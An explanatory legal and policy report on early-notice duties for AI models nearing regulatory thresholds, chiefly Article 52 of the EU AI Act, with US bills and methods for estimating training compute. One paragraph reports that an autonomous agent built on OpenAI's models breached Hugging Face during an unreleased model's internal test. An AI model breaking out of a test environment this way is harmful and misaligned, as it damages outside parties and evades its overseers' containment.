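# Legal duties to notify regulators before an AI threshold is reached

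## Why some AI rules ask for notice before a threshold is reached

A regulatory threshold is a level of something measurable, such as income, tonnes of a pollutant or workforce size, beyond which a law gives people and companies extra duties. Laws on artificial intelligence mostly base their thresholds on the amount of computation used to build a model and on what the model can do.

Most AI rules with a threshold apply only once a model has crossed it. A few also require the developer to give early notice, which is a report to a regulator that is due before the model meets the threshold. The main example in force is Article 52 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. It gives a developer two weeks to report from the moment it becomes known that a model will meet the test for the Act's stricter class of models.

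### Developers plan compute and discover capability

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its output fits the training data. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model. The totals are so large that laws write them as powers of ten, and the figure that matters most in Europe is 10^25, a one followed by 25 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second at full speed, would need between eleven and twelve days to perform that many.

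The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains how the EU AI Act uses training compute to classify models. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Some general-purpose models are classed as models with systemic risk because their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class once its cumulative training compute exceeds the EU compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious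 incidents to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models) and protect the models against theft and attack.

The class is defined by capability, and the number of arithmetic operations used in training serves as a proxy. One advantage of this proxy is that it allows early notice. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of a passage from the Act's preamble, argues that training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning and that developers allocate computing resources at the outset, so they can know before training ends whether the model will pass the threshold.

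A developer learns what a model can do by testing it after some or all of its training. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) write in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that capabilities are often unpredictable, so the risks of the most advanced systems keep changing. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack. A company can set such a threshold years in advance and still not know, when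 training begins, whether its next model will meet it.

A developer knows a model's training compute early, but compute tracks danger only loosely, and the people who drafted these laws knew that. A provider above the EU threshold may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may, on its own initiative, put a model below the threshold in the same class. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when technological change requires it. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and a Commerce Department official would review it at least every two years, taking into account gains in how efficiently developers use hardware. As introduced, though, the bill lets the official only raise the threshold. Better algorithms also let a smaller training run produce the same dangerous skill, and a threshold that can only rise would miss that run.

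Some financial thresholds can be predicted too. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would cover systems whose training cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, which a developer can predict about as easily as a FLOP count. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), an operator that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, which nobody knows until the sales are in.

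### Four triggers

A trigger is the event that starts a notification duty. AI laws and proposals use four kinds of trigger. A hypothetical company training a model for the European market shows how they differ.

- Reached: the model has met the threshold. The company adds its later fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) to the original run, finds that the total has passed 10^25 FLOP, and reports it.
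- Expected: the developer knows, or could foresee, that the model will meet the threshold. The company meant to stop at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but halfway through it decides to train for longer, and its engineers now project a total of 1.3 × 10^25. The duty starts although the model is still below the line.
- Planned: the developer intends or starts work that would meet the threshold. In January the company's board approves a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which begins in June. The duty starts in January or in June, depending on whether the law is about intentions or about first steps.
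- Warning: a test shows a lower level that somebody set as a warning. The company regards a model as dangerous if it can break into a well-defended corporate network unaided. It files a report earlier than that, when a model first manages to break into a small practice network.

Breaking into the practice network is a precursory capability, a simpler skill that a model needs before it can acquire a particular dangerous one.

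Article 52 covers both thresholds that have been reached and thresholds that are expected to be reached. Wording based on a developer's plans is more common in American legislation. In Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, the definition of a frontier developer includes a person who has begun training and "intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the law's threshold. The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill that never became law, counted a person as a developer for "taking steps to initiate a training run". Both phrases appear in definitions, which determine who the rules cover. A duty to notify anyone would need a further provision.

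The planned and expected triggers will often be met at the same time, because a company that has approved a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP also knows roughly how much compute the run will use. They differ when a company that had not planned to cross the threshold changes its mind during the run and then knows that it will.

Developers also use their own, finer scales. Their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks, define tiers of systemic risk, usually based on what a model can do. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and providers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It also calls for forecasts of when a provider's models will reach the next tier.

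### What a regulator can do with the time

The value of an early notice depends on what officials do between receiving it and the model's release. The obvious use is to prepare tests. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a report about new cyber or biological capabilities, after which national security experts in government could propose further evaluations of the model or new governance measures. Officials can also ask questions before the developer's plans are final. The paper's list of things to report includes upcoming training runs, with their data, objectives and techniques, all of which a developer can still change before a run begins. Some reports are better handled by another agency, and a few months' notice gives a general AI regulator time to brief cybersecurity or biosecurity officials.

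Officials would also like to check a model's safeguards before anyone outside the company has the model. This matters most when the developer plans to release it as open source, because anyone can then download and run it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Recital 112 mentions this case specifically because, after such a release, the measures needed to comply with the Act "may be more difficult to implement".

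A breach that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 is another reason to require notice before release. OpenAI said that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast, the breach began inside one of OpenAI's own tests and involved a model that the company had not released. Regulators would not have learned about that model under a reporting duty tied to release. It is less clear that early notice would have prevented the breach. Officials would have known that the model was coming, but they would still have had to ask how OpenAI was containing its tests.

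These reasons for notice assume a competent recipient. Kolt and colleagues want recipients to be able to keep highly sensitive information secure, understand it, act on it with legal authority and stay independent, and they concede that governments will need a lot of time and talent to meet these standards. Their case for reporting relies on analogies with aviation, finance and healthcare, where firms have long had to report. Their paper is a proposal, and several of them worked at Google DeepMind, which would itself be filing such reports. The EU duty is too new to provide the missing evidence, because the Commission could enforce it with fines only from 2 August 2026.

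### The cost of asking earlier

A notice filed before a threshold is reached relies on a forecast, and earlier forecasts are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a company reports a plan to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but stops four-fifths of the way through, perhaps because the model has stopped improving. The run ends at 0.96 × 10^25, below the EU threshold of 10^25, and the AI Office has prepared for a model that doesn't meet the compute threshold. Another company might plan to use 0.9 × 10^25, file nothing, and later extend the run by a fifth, to 1.08 × 10^25. A duty based only on the original plan would not cover that model. Requiring notice only after the threshold is crossed avoids both errors, but it leaves officials with only the time remaining before release.

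Mistaken notices take up officials' attention and make companies disclose commercially sensitive details about models that turn out not to matter. How many mistaken notices are acceptable seems to depend on what a notice triggers. A false alarm does little harm when the immediate result is a file for the AI Office to read. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, attaches a much stricter consequence to 10^25 operations. Under the House version, as described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train or modify a system at or above that level until a new federal department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. A mistaken forecast that a model would reach the threshold could therefore stop a project.

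AI policy more broadly faces the same tension, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls an evidence dilemma. Governments that respond too soon risk entrenching policies that do not work, while those that wait may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report describes SB 53 as an attempt to ease the dilemma by getting companies to produce evidence first. Early notice does this on a smaller scale, since it informs officials before they have to decide anything.

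Forecasts are even weaker for capability thresholds. This makes a warning trigger attractive, because it relies on a test result instead of a prediction. It still involves some prediction, since it only helps if the precursory capability appears before the dangerous one and leaves enough time for someone to act.

### Law, dropped rules and proposals in December 2026

The early-notice duty clearly in force is the European one. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the provision as of 27 July 2026, includes the amendments from the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act, and retains the two-week deadline. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, but these centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

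For a while, the United States had a federal duty to report planned training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to give the government information about training activities, at first for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department dropped its proposed reporting rule under the order.

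The remaining examples are only proposals. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would cover developers from the start of a training run. However, they would have to publish information about a new model when they deploy it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Trahan is reworking the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. By 26 November she had published a summary but no bill text. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, came closer to proposing early notice. His outline for legislation includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains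 an advanced model, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Such an assessment would give early notice only if the company also sent it to a regulator at that point.

In other drafts, the reporting period starts later. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident. A bill that Anthropic has been circulating in Washington, covered in October by CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, would give independent evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk they find. The accord that Trump and the heads of the large AI companies signed in September is voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want firmer rules, but Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

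## When a developer knows that its model will meet the EU threshold

Article 52(1) of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the threshold requirement, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. A company can use its training logs to find the day its model passed the threshold, but it is much harder to say when the company first knew the model would pass. The Act does not define that kind of knowledge.

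### What Article 52(1) requires

A provider must notify without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. One that has its figures ready on the third day but files on the fourteenth may therefore be late, although the Act does not define delay.

The duty to notify in Article 52(1) applies to models that meet the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which covers high-impact capabilities, the kind that define the systemic-risk class. Training compute above the threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. Read literally, the duty would also apply to a developer that expects an unusually efficient model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, to match the best models available. The plain-language summary that the European Commission publishes with the article supports this reading, because it lists high-impact capabilities alongside the compute threshold, but the summary has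 no legal force.

The Commission's formal interpretation is narrower. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider has to notify only when its model meets, or will meet, a requirement that leads to the presumption. That phrase comes from recital 112. For now, two facts count. One is training compute above 10^25 FLOP. The other concerns a company that modifies somebody else's model with systemic risk. If the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original, the company becomes a provider in its own right and must notify. For an original of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the line is 2 × 10^25. (The guidelines cite this criterion as paragraph 60, but it is in paragraph 63.)

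According to Recital 112, advance planning leaves providers "able to know" early whether a model will meet the threshold. But the article is about what has become known, and a company may not know something it could find out.

### Estimating before the run starts

Paragraphs 30 and 31 of the guidelines, which the Commission issued on 18 July 2025, turn the recital's reasoning into a procedure. It centres on the large pre-training run, which uses a large amount of data to build a model's general abilities. Smaller experiments may come before this run, and fine-tuning may follow it. The Commission reasons that since planning takes place before the large run, providers should also estimate the model's cumulative training compute before it starts.

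If the estimate passes 10^25 FLOP, the provider should notify without delay and within two weeks. If it falls short, the provider should closely monitor the compute it has used and expects to use, and notify if the forecast passes the threshold. Suppose a company estimates 7 × 10^24 FLOP, files no notice, and starts its run on 10 March. On 4 May the model is still improving, and management extends the run to a projected 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The notice is due by 18 May, even if the compute used will not pass the threshold until July.

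The European Commission treats everything that a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, including further training after release. A provider that releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore has to keep monitoring its training compute, because further training could take the model past the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Paragraph 31 is unclear about a company whose estimate falls just below the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that, in the provider's best judgement, are accurate to within 30%, so a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 could actually reach 1.17 × 10^25. Going by the estimated value alone, the company should only monitor. But the same paragraph begins with a looser test, under which a provider may have to notify if it can "reasonably foresee" that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement. An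 estimate of 9 × 10^24 might well satisfy that test. The guidelines do not reconcile the two tests, so the company would be wise either to notify or to write down why it expects to stay below the threshold.

### What changed after the April 2025 draft

An earlier, less strict version of the procedure appeared in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which opened in April 2025. Under that version, providers had to estimate only the compute for pre-training before the run began. The AI Office accepted that the cumulative total might be larger and that providers might not know it at that stage, but thought this mattered little because pre-training still made up the vast majority of the total.

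The final guidelines count cumulative compute from the start. A company might plan 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, followed by 4 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other later work. Under the draft, it would have started its run without notifying, and the notification period would have begun once it knew that the later stages would push the total past the threshold. Under the final guidelines, its projected total is 1.2 × 10^25 before the run starts, so it should notify. The change matters more as developers put a larger share of their compute into the later stages.

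The phrase "reasonably foresee" is also new. The AI Office had written about when a provider "knows" and about monitoring compute in order to know, which is closer to the article. The draft covered notification under the heading of estimating compute, in a passage that told providers to estimate, notify or monitor. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, is therefore not quite right to treat notification as a topic that the draft did not address in detail.

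### Actual knowledge or reasonable foresight

The Commission's guidelines broaden Article 52(1) in two ways. They read "becomes known" as "can reasonably foresee", which would cover a company that should have done the calculation but didn't. They also read "will be met" as "reasonably likely to be met", which requires only a probability rather than something close to certainty.

A provider could make a respectable argument from the text for the narrow reading, under which only actual knowledge starts the notification period. The Act's definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects", so the drafters could have put a foreseeability test in Article 52(1), but they did not. The notice must also contain information showing that the requirement "has been met", which fits badly with a forecast. The penalties also support the narrow reading, because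 the Commission can fine a provider that fails to notify, and courts are usually reluctant to let an authority punish people under a duty that it has widened through guidance.

The case for the broad reading rests mainly on the purpose of the notice. Recital 112 describes it as a way for the AI Office to anticipate releases and for providers to engage with the office early on. If only actual knowledge counted, a company could avoid the deadline that a careful estimate would trigger by not estimating at all, and would have none until its model crossed the threshold. Lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted that. The wording also leaves some room for the broad reading, because "it becomes known" does not specify who must know. Nor can "will be met" easily mean certainty, since chips fail, budgets change and companies abandon models, so nobody knows for sure that an unfinished run will reach a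 given total. If certainty were required, the early part of the duty would apply only in the last days before a model crossed the threshold, and it would add almost nothing to the duty to report a threshold already reached.

The Commission's use of foresight in place of knowledge seems easier to defend than its use of "reasonably likely" in place of "will". A company that has approved the chips, the training time and the size of a run has all the facts it needs to calculate the total compute, so a court could fairly treat it as knowing that total. But a company that thinks it has a 60% chance of extending a run past 10^25 FLOP can truthfully say that it does not know that the requirement will be met, and the wording of the article supports it.

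The European Commission does not always use the wider test. Its General FAQ follows the article's wording, under which providers must notify when it becomes known that the model will meet the threshold.

The European Commission states in paragraph 9 of its guidelines that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. It also states that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that relies on the narrow reading should expect to have to defend it. A ruling would probably follow a provider's challenge to a fine. The Commission had no power to impose fines before 2 August 2026, so the question could stay open for years.

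The dispute makes little difference for most large runs. A company that has approved a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP both knows and foresees that it will pass the 10^25 threshold. The dispute matters for companies near the threshold and for the exact date on which the notification period begins. In a hypothetical case, a planning team drafts a run of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP on 12 January, the board approves it on 2 February, training starts on 9 March and the total passes 10^25 on 20 June.

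| What starts the two weeks | Start | Last day to notify |
|---|---|---|
| The team's plan, if approval was already likely | 12 January | 26 January |
| The board's approval | 2 February | 16 February |
| An estimate made on the day training starts | 9 March | 23 March |
| The model passing the threshold | 20 June | 4 July |

The broad reading supports the January date if the board usually approves what the team proposes. The narrow reading supports February at the earliest. The March date comes from reading paragraph 31 by itself, since it only requires providers to make an estimate before the run starts. A company that waited until March would have to explain why it had not known in February, when its board had the figure.

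### Whose knowledge counts

Neither Article 52(1) nor the guidelines specify who in a company has to know that a model will meet the threshold. People in the company may find out at different times. For example, an engineer may see from a dashboard in April that a training run will exceed the threshold, tell a manager in May and get confirmation from the finance department in June.

EU competition law offers a rough analogy. There, the Court has held companies responsible for the conduct of people authorised to act for them, even when senior management knew nothing about it. By that standard, the notification period would start when the people in charge of the training run knew that the model would meet the threshold, and a company couldn't delay its deadline by keeping the forecast from its lawyers. An intern's guess would presumably not count. However, the Court could treat a duty to report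 differently from a cartel.

It is harder to establish when a provider knows if other organizations train the model. When one company commissions a model from another and releases it, the client is the provider, but the contractor may know the compute total months earlier. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, who may depend on reports from several members with their own clusters. On the broad reading, a provider in either position ought to ask for this information. A contract that requires the developer to share its forecasts, and any changes to them, within a day or two would remove most of the doubt about when the provider knew.

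### Approved budgets and runs that may stop early

An approved budget is usually good evidence of knowledge, since the recital relies on this upfront allocation. But a budget for chips may cover several models. Ten thousand chips that can reach 10^25 FLOP in under twelve days could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 in six months, many times the EU threshold, but a company that reserves them for that long may plan to use them for a dozen small models. It seems reasonable to start the notification period when the company assigns a specific amount of the budget to a particular model, whether or not it has spent any of the money.

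The Commission tells providers to estimate training compute before the large pre-training run and to notify if the estimate is high enough. This instruction only makes sense if the duty to notify can arise before the run starts. A provider could object that it had no model to notify anyone about in February, since the Commission dates a model's lifecycle from the start of that run. Waiting until the run starts would follow the rules more literally, but it is riskier.

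Some companies approve training in stages and decide after each one whether to continue. If the approved stage ends at 6 × 10^24 FLOP and a second stage would bring the total to 1.3 × 10^25, the company does not know that the model will meet the threshold. Whether it is "reasonably likely" to do so depends on the company's record and on how the model is performing. A developer that has continued nine of its last ten staged runs will struggle to argue that the second stage is uncertain. One that has budgeted for the second stage only in case of a breakthrough has a much better argument. The ordinary risk that a run might fail should not delay a notice, because every run carries that risk and an exception for it would cover them all.

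A company that files a notice and later cancels the run seems to suffer little harm. A notice alone does not subject the model to the heavier duties, which apply once the model meets the condition. A model whose training stops at 4 × 10^24 FLOP therefore never acquires them through the compute threshold. The company will have disclosed a plan that it might have preferred to keep private, although the law obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets. The guidelines' passage on notification does not mention withdrawing a notice, but the obvious course would be to send the AI Office a short letter explaining that the run has stopped.

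### A model with no planned EU release

The duty to notify is best read as applying to a developer that intends to place its model on the EU market, even before release. The Act imposes the duty on the "relevant provider", and a provider is somebody who places a model on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Taken literally, these definitions would mean there was no duty to notify before release, because no model would have a provider until then. But the European Commission's FAQ describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", and the guidelines refer in several places to companies training a model with a view to placing it on the market.

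If that is right, a developer that trains a model using 5 × 10^25 FLOP purely for research, or for sale only outside the EU, does not have to file a notification. Three complications make this conclusion less safe to rely on.

- Internal use can count as placing on the market. The guidelines include models that a company uses for internal processes essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that never leaves the building but does much of the work behind a product sold in Europe could qualify. Recital 97, which the AI Office quotes in its consultation paper, exempts purely internal processes that do neither of these things, then adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
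- A customer can bring the model into the EU. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and the customer builds it into a product sold there, the European Commission regards the developer as the provider, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market. Saying nothing about Europe is not enough. Where the developer has excluded it, the customer becomes the provider and takes on the duty to notify, possibly without knowing how much compute the model took.
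- The company may not have decided. It knows in January that the model will pass the compute threshold and decides only in September to sell it in Europe. On the narrow reading, the two weeks start in September. The Commission could reply that the release was foreseeable all along, particularly if the company has sold all its earlier models there.

Orrick points out that the Commission promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, before a model reaches the market, but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation. A company that has not decided whether to release its model in the EU can probably protect itself most easily by notifying early and saying so.

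### The deadline of August 2025

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, when several companies were already training models. The Commission expected any provider that had trained, was training or was planning to train a model with systemic risk, and intended to release it after that date, to notify within two weeks, by 16 August 2025. Because this covered companies that were only planning to train, it supports the broad reading, or at least shows that the Commission held it from the start.

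Providers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies the later date to such a model throughout its lifecycle. Since further training by the same provider does not create a new model, an updated version built on the same pre-training run seems to keep the 2027 date, even if the update is recent. A model built on a new large pre-training run does not get the extension.

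The Commission could not enforce these duties in the first year, but it insisted that they still applied. It asked companies that expected trouble complying to contact the AI Office proactively, and offered particular consideration to providers that had never released a model with systemic risk in the EU.

### If the Commission adds benchmarks

Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the compute threshold and add benchmarks or other indicators through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers granted by a law. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the duty would work as it does now but apply to fewer companies. Adding a benchmark, a standard test that scores models, would change how a provider knows that its model will meet the threshold.

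Suppose a delegated act presumed high-impact capabilities in any model that scored above 70% on a particular benchmark. The recital's argument from planning would not apply, because providers do not allocate a benchmark score in advance as they do compute. A provider might score 55% with a half-trained version of its model and forecast from the trend that the finished model would score 75%. Under the guidelines' test, that forecast could start the two-week notification period. On the narrow reading, the period would more likely start when a version of the model first scored above 70%. A provider that ran the benchmark only once, after training, would then not have to give early notice. The score would also depend on how much fine-tuning the provider did and which tools it let the model use.

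When providers argue that a model should escape the stricter class, the Commission already expects them to include actual or forecast benchmark results, for example from an analysis of how scores rise with scale. But providers make that argument voluntarily, and a wrong forecast would not cause them to miss a deadline. A delegated act that relied on a benchmark would need to state when providers must run the test and how certain a forecast must be. It would also need a transitional rule. Otherwise, providers would have to give notice of every model already above the new threshold within two weeks of the act taking effect.

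No delegated act has changed the trigger so far, and the 10^25 figure still appears in the Commission's FAQ. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. The Commission had not committed to changing it.

The Digital Omnibus kept the two-week deadline. The Commission's consolidated text marks the passages that the package added or amended, and it marks none in Article 52. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendments, which mainly postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, do not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models. The guidelines do not seem to have changed either, since their download page still carries the publication date of 18 July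 2025. Under paragraph 116, the Commission will review them as soon as practical experience, a court ruling or developments in the technology make that necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them.

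## Estimating training compute before training is finished

A provider can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. The European Commission explains how in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines. The provider lists the computation that counts, converts it into FLOP with one of two formulas, and compares the total with the 10^25 threshold. It must redo parts of the estimate whenever the plan changes.

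### Work that counts

Recital 111 of the AI Act gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what counts toward cumulative training compute. The European Commission doesn't try to give a complete list because training methods change too quickly. Its general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Compute that directly updates the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, always counts.

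Post-training refines a model after the large pre-training run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They can therefore fix the length of pre-training in advance much more easily than the length of post-training.

Synthetic data is material that a model has generated for use in training. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider has to count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100, because it could not have picked the ten without the rest.

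A new model's compute total also includes the compute that produced any weights it reuses. Weights are the values that parameters have after training, and a developer can reuse them by averaging the weights of two models or by starting a new run from the weights of an old one.

The Commission uses a narrower count for the 10^23 FLOP rule of thumb that identifies general-purpose models, including only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A company can't simply reuse that total for the 10^25 test, because it may leave out a large amount of compute used to generate synthetic data.

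### Work the provider can leave out

The European Commission gives six examples of compute that a provider need not include, and says the list may change:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses)
- work that improves the model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research or failed experiments in generating data
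- training the parent model in distillation, a technique in which one model learns from the outputs of another
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- recomputing intermediate results that the training software deleted to save memory.

Some of these exclusions are narrower than they may seem. Red-teaming no longer qualifies as purely diagnostic if the provider uses the transcripts as training data. Rejected samples from a successful batch of synthetic data still count, although a failed batch does not. The provider does not have to count the compute used to train the parent model, but it apparently has to count the compute used to generate training examples with that model, since those examples are synthetic data.

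The exclusion for public data could also be abused. The Commission made it because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That makes sense for material a developer finds on the internet, but the text includes no requirement about who generated the data. A company that published its own synthetic data set could argue that the compute used to generate it no longer counts.

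### The hardware formula

The first formula starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips and L is how long they run, in seconds. H is the peak theoretical performance of one chip, in FLOP per second. U is the average utilisation, the percentage of that peak that the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. For a mixture of chips, H is an average weighted by the number of each type.

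The European Commission applies the formula to an unnamed language model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time to train. H100s are Nvidia chips with a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

A provider can look up H in a data sheet, as long as it picks the figure for the right number format. The 989 TFLOP/s figure is for a 16-bit format. Chips work faster in less precise formats, and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a company that trains in 8-bit arithmetic should use the higher 8-bit peak.

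Utilisation (U) is much harder to predict. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports a measured median of about 19% to 21% for small Turkish legal models trained on H100s. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 21% for pre-training an Italian model on older chips, 8% for a middle stage of training and less than 10% for post-training. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of 85% for the first stage of further training on Qwen3.5, an openly available model, which is about four times the *Mecellem Models* median and the *EngGPT2* pre-training average.

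Part of the gap may come from two meanings of "utilisation". Monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip is busy, but a chip can be busy almost all the time while doing only a fifth of the arithmetic it could. The formula works only if U is the share of peak arithmetic. The Commission doesn't say this explicitly, so a provider should check which figure its engineers have supplied.

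### The architecture formula

The second formula starts from the model and its data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula 6 × P × D, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Tokens count twice if the developer trains on them twice. The 6 is the sum of two steps that training repeats for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, and the training software then works backwards to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) gives this breakdown. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model has 3.8 billion parameters and is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

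The Commission offers this approximation for large dense transformers. The transformer is the design behind most language models, and a dense one uses all its parameters for every token. Many newer models use a mixture of experts instead, in which each token passes through only part of the model. For these, as Chen and colleagues explain, P should be the number of parameters active per token. Ciarfaglia and colleagues, for example, trained a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, on 2.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP with the active parameters and 2.4 × 10^23 with all of them. The active-parameter estimate is within about a fifth of their own hardware-based count of 5.7 × 10^22.

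Reinforcement learning needs a further adjustment, because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts two operations per parameter for each token the model generates and six for each token it trains on. An attempt that the model both writes and learns from therefore takes eight operations per parameter per token, and 6PD would miss a quarter of that. Wilhelm's *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) adds a third component, the compute for running whatever model scores the attempts. The Commission excludes the training of reward models but does not mention running them, so running them probably counts under the general rule. Chen and colleagues included this compute, which used a separate group of 32 chips and came to less than 6% of their total.

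### One run, from plan to threshold

Suppose a company plans to pre-train a model on 6,000 H100 chips for 45 days and expects 40% utilisation. Each chip has a peak rate of 989 × 10^12 operations a second, so the cluster would perform 6,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40, or about 2.37 × 10^18, operations a second. That is about 2.05 × 10^23 FLOP a day and 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP over 45 days, which is below the threshold.

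The company can check this estimate against its data plan. If it intends to train on 15.4 trillion tokens, the architecture formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.54 × 10^13, which is also 9.2 × 10^24. A large difference between the two results would mean one of the inputs was wrong, most likely the utilisation.

The plan also includes ten days of post-training on the same chips. At the same utilisation, this adds about 2.05 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The model crosses the threshold after 48.8 days, less than four days into post-training.

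Suppose the company approves everything on day 0, the day training starts. It then knows that the model will meet the threshold, so its notice is due by day 14. If the notice period began only when the model crossed the threshold, the notice would be due by day 63, eight days after training ended.

In a variation, the company approves only pre-training at first and decides on day 40 to add the ten days of post-training. Its estimate on day 0 was 9.2 × 10^24, so it only had to monitor its compute. The decision on day 40 raises the forecast above the threshold, and the notice is due by day 54, one day before training ends. The AI Office's notice is therefore due forty days later than in the first version, although the company trains the same model on the same schedule.

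That gives the company a reason to approve post-training late. If the company had post-trained all its earlier models, the European Commission would have good grounds to object, because the company could reasonably have foreseen on day 0 that it would post-train this one. The company can safely rely on the day-54 deadline only if the extra training is a real change of plan.

Utilisation changes the result too. The table keeps the 55 days and the 6,000 chips and varies only U.

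| Utilisation | Total after 55 days | Crosses 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% throughout | 1.1 × 10^25 | day 49 |
| 50% throughout | 1.4 × 10^25 | day 40 |
| 20% throughout | 5.6 × 10^24 | never |
| 40% in pre-training, 10% in post-training | 9.7 × 10^24 | never |

In the last row, the model stays under the threshold because post-training uses the chips less efficiently. Utilisation during those ten days would have to be just over 15% for the model to cross it.

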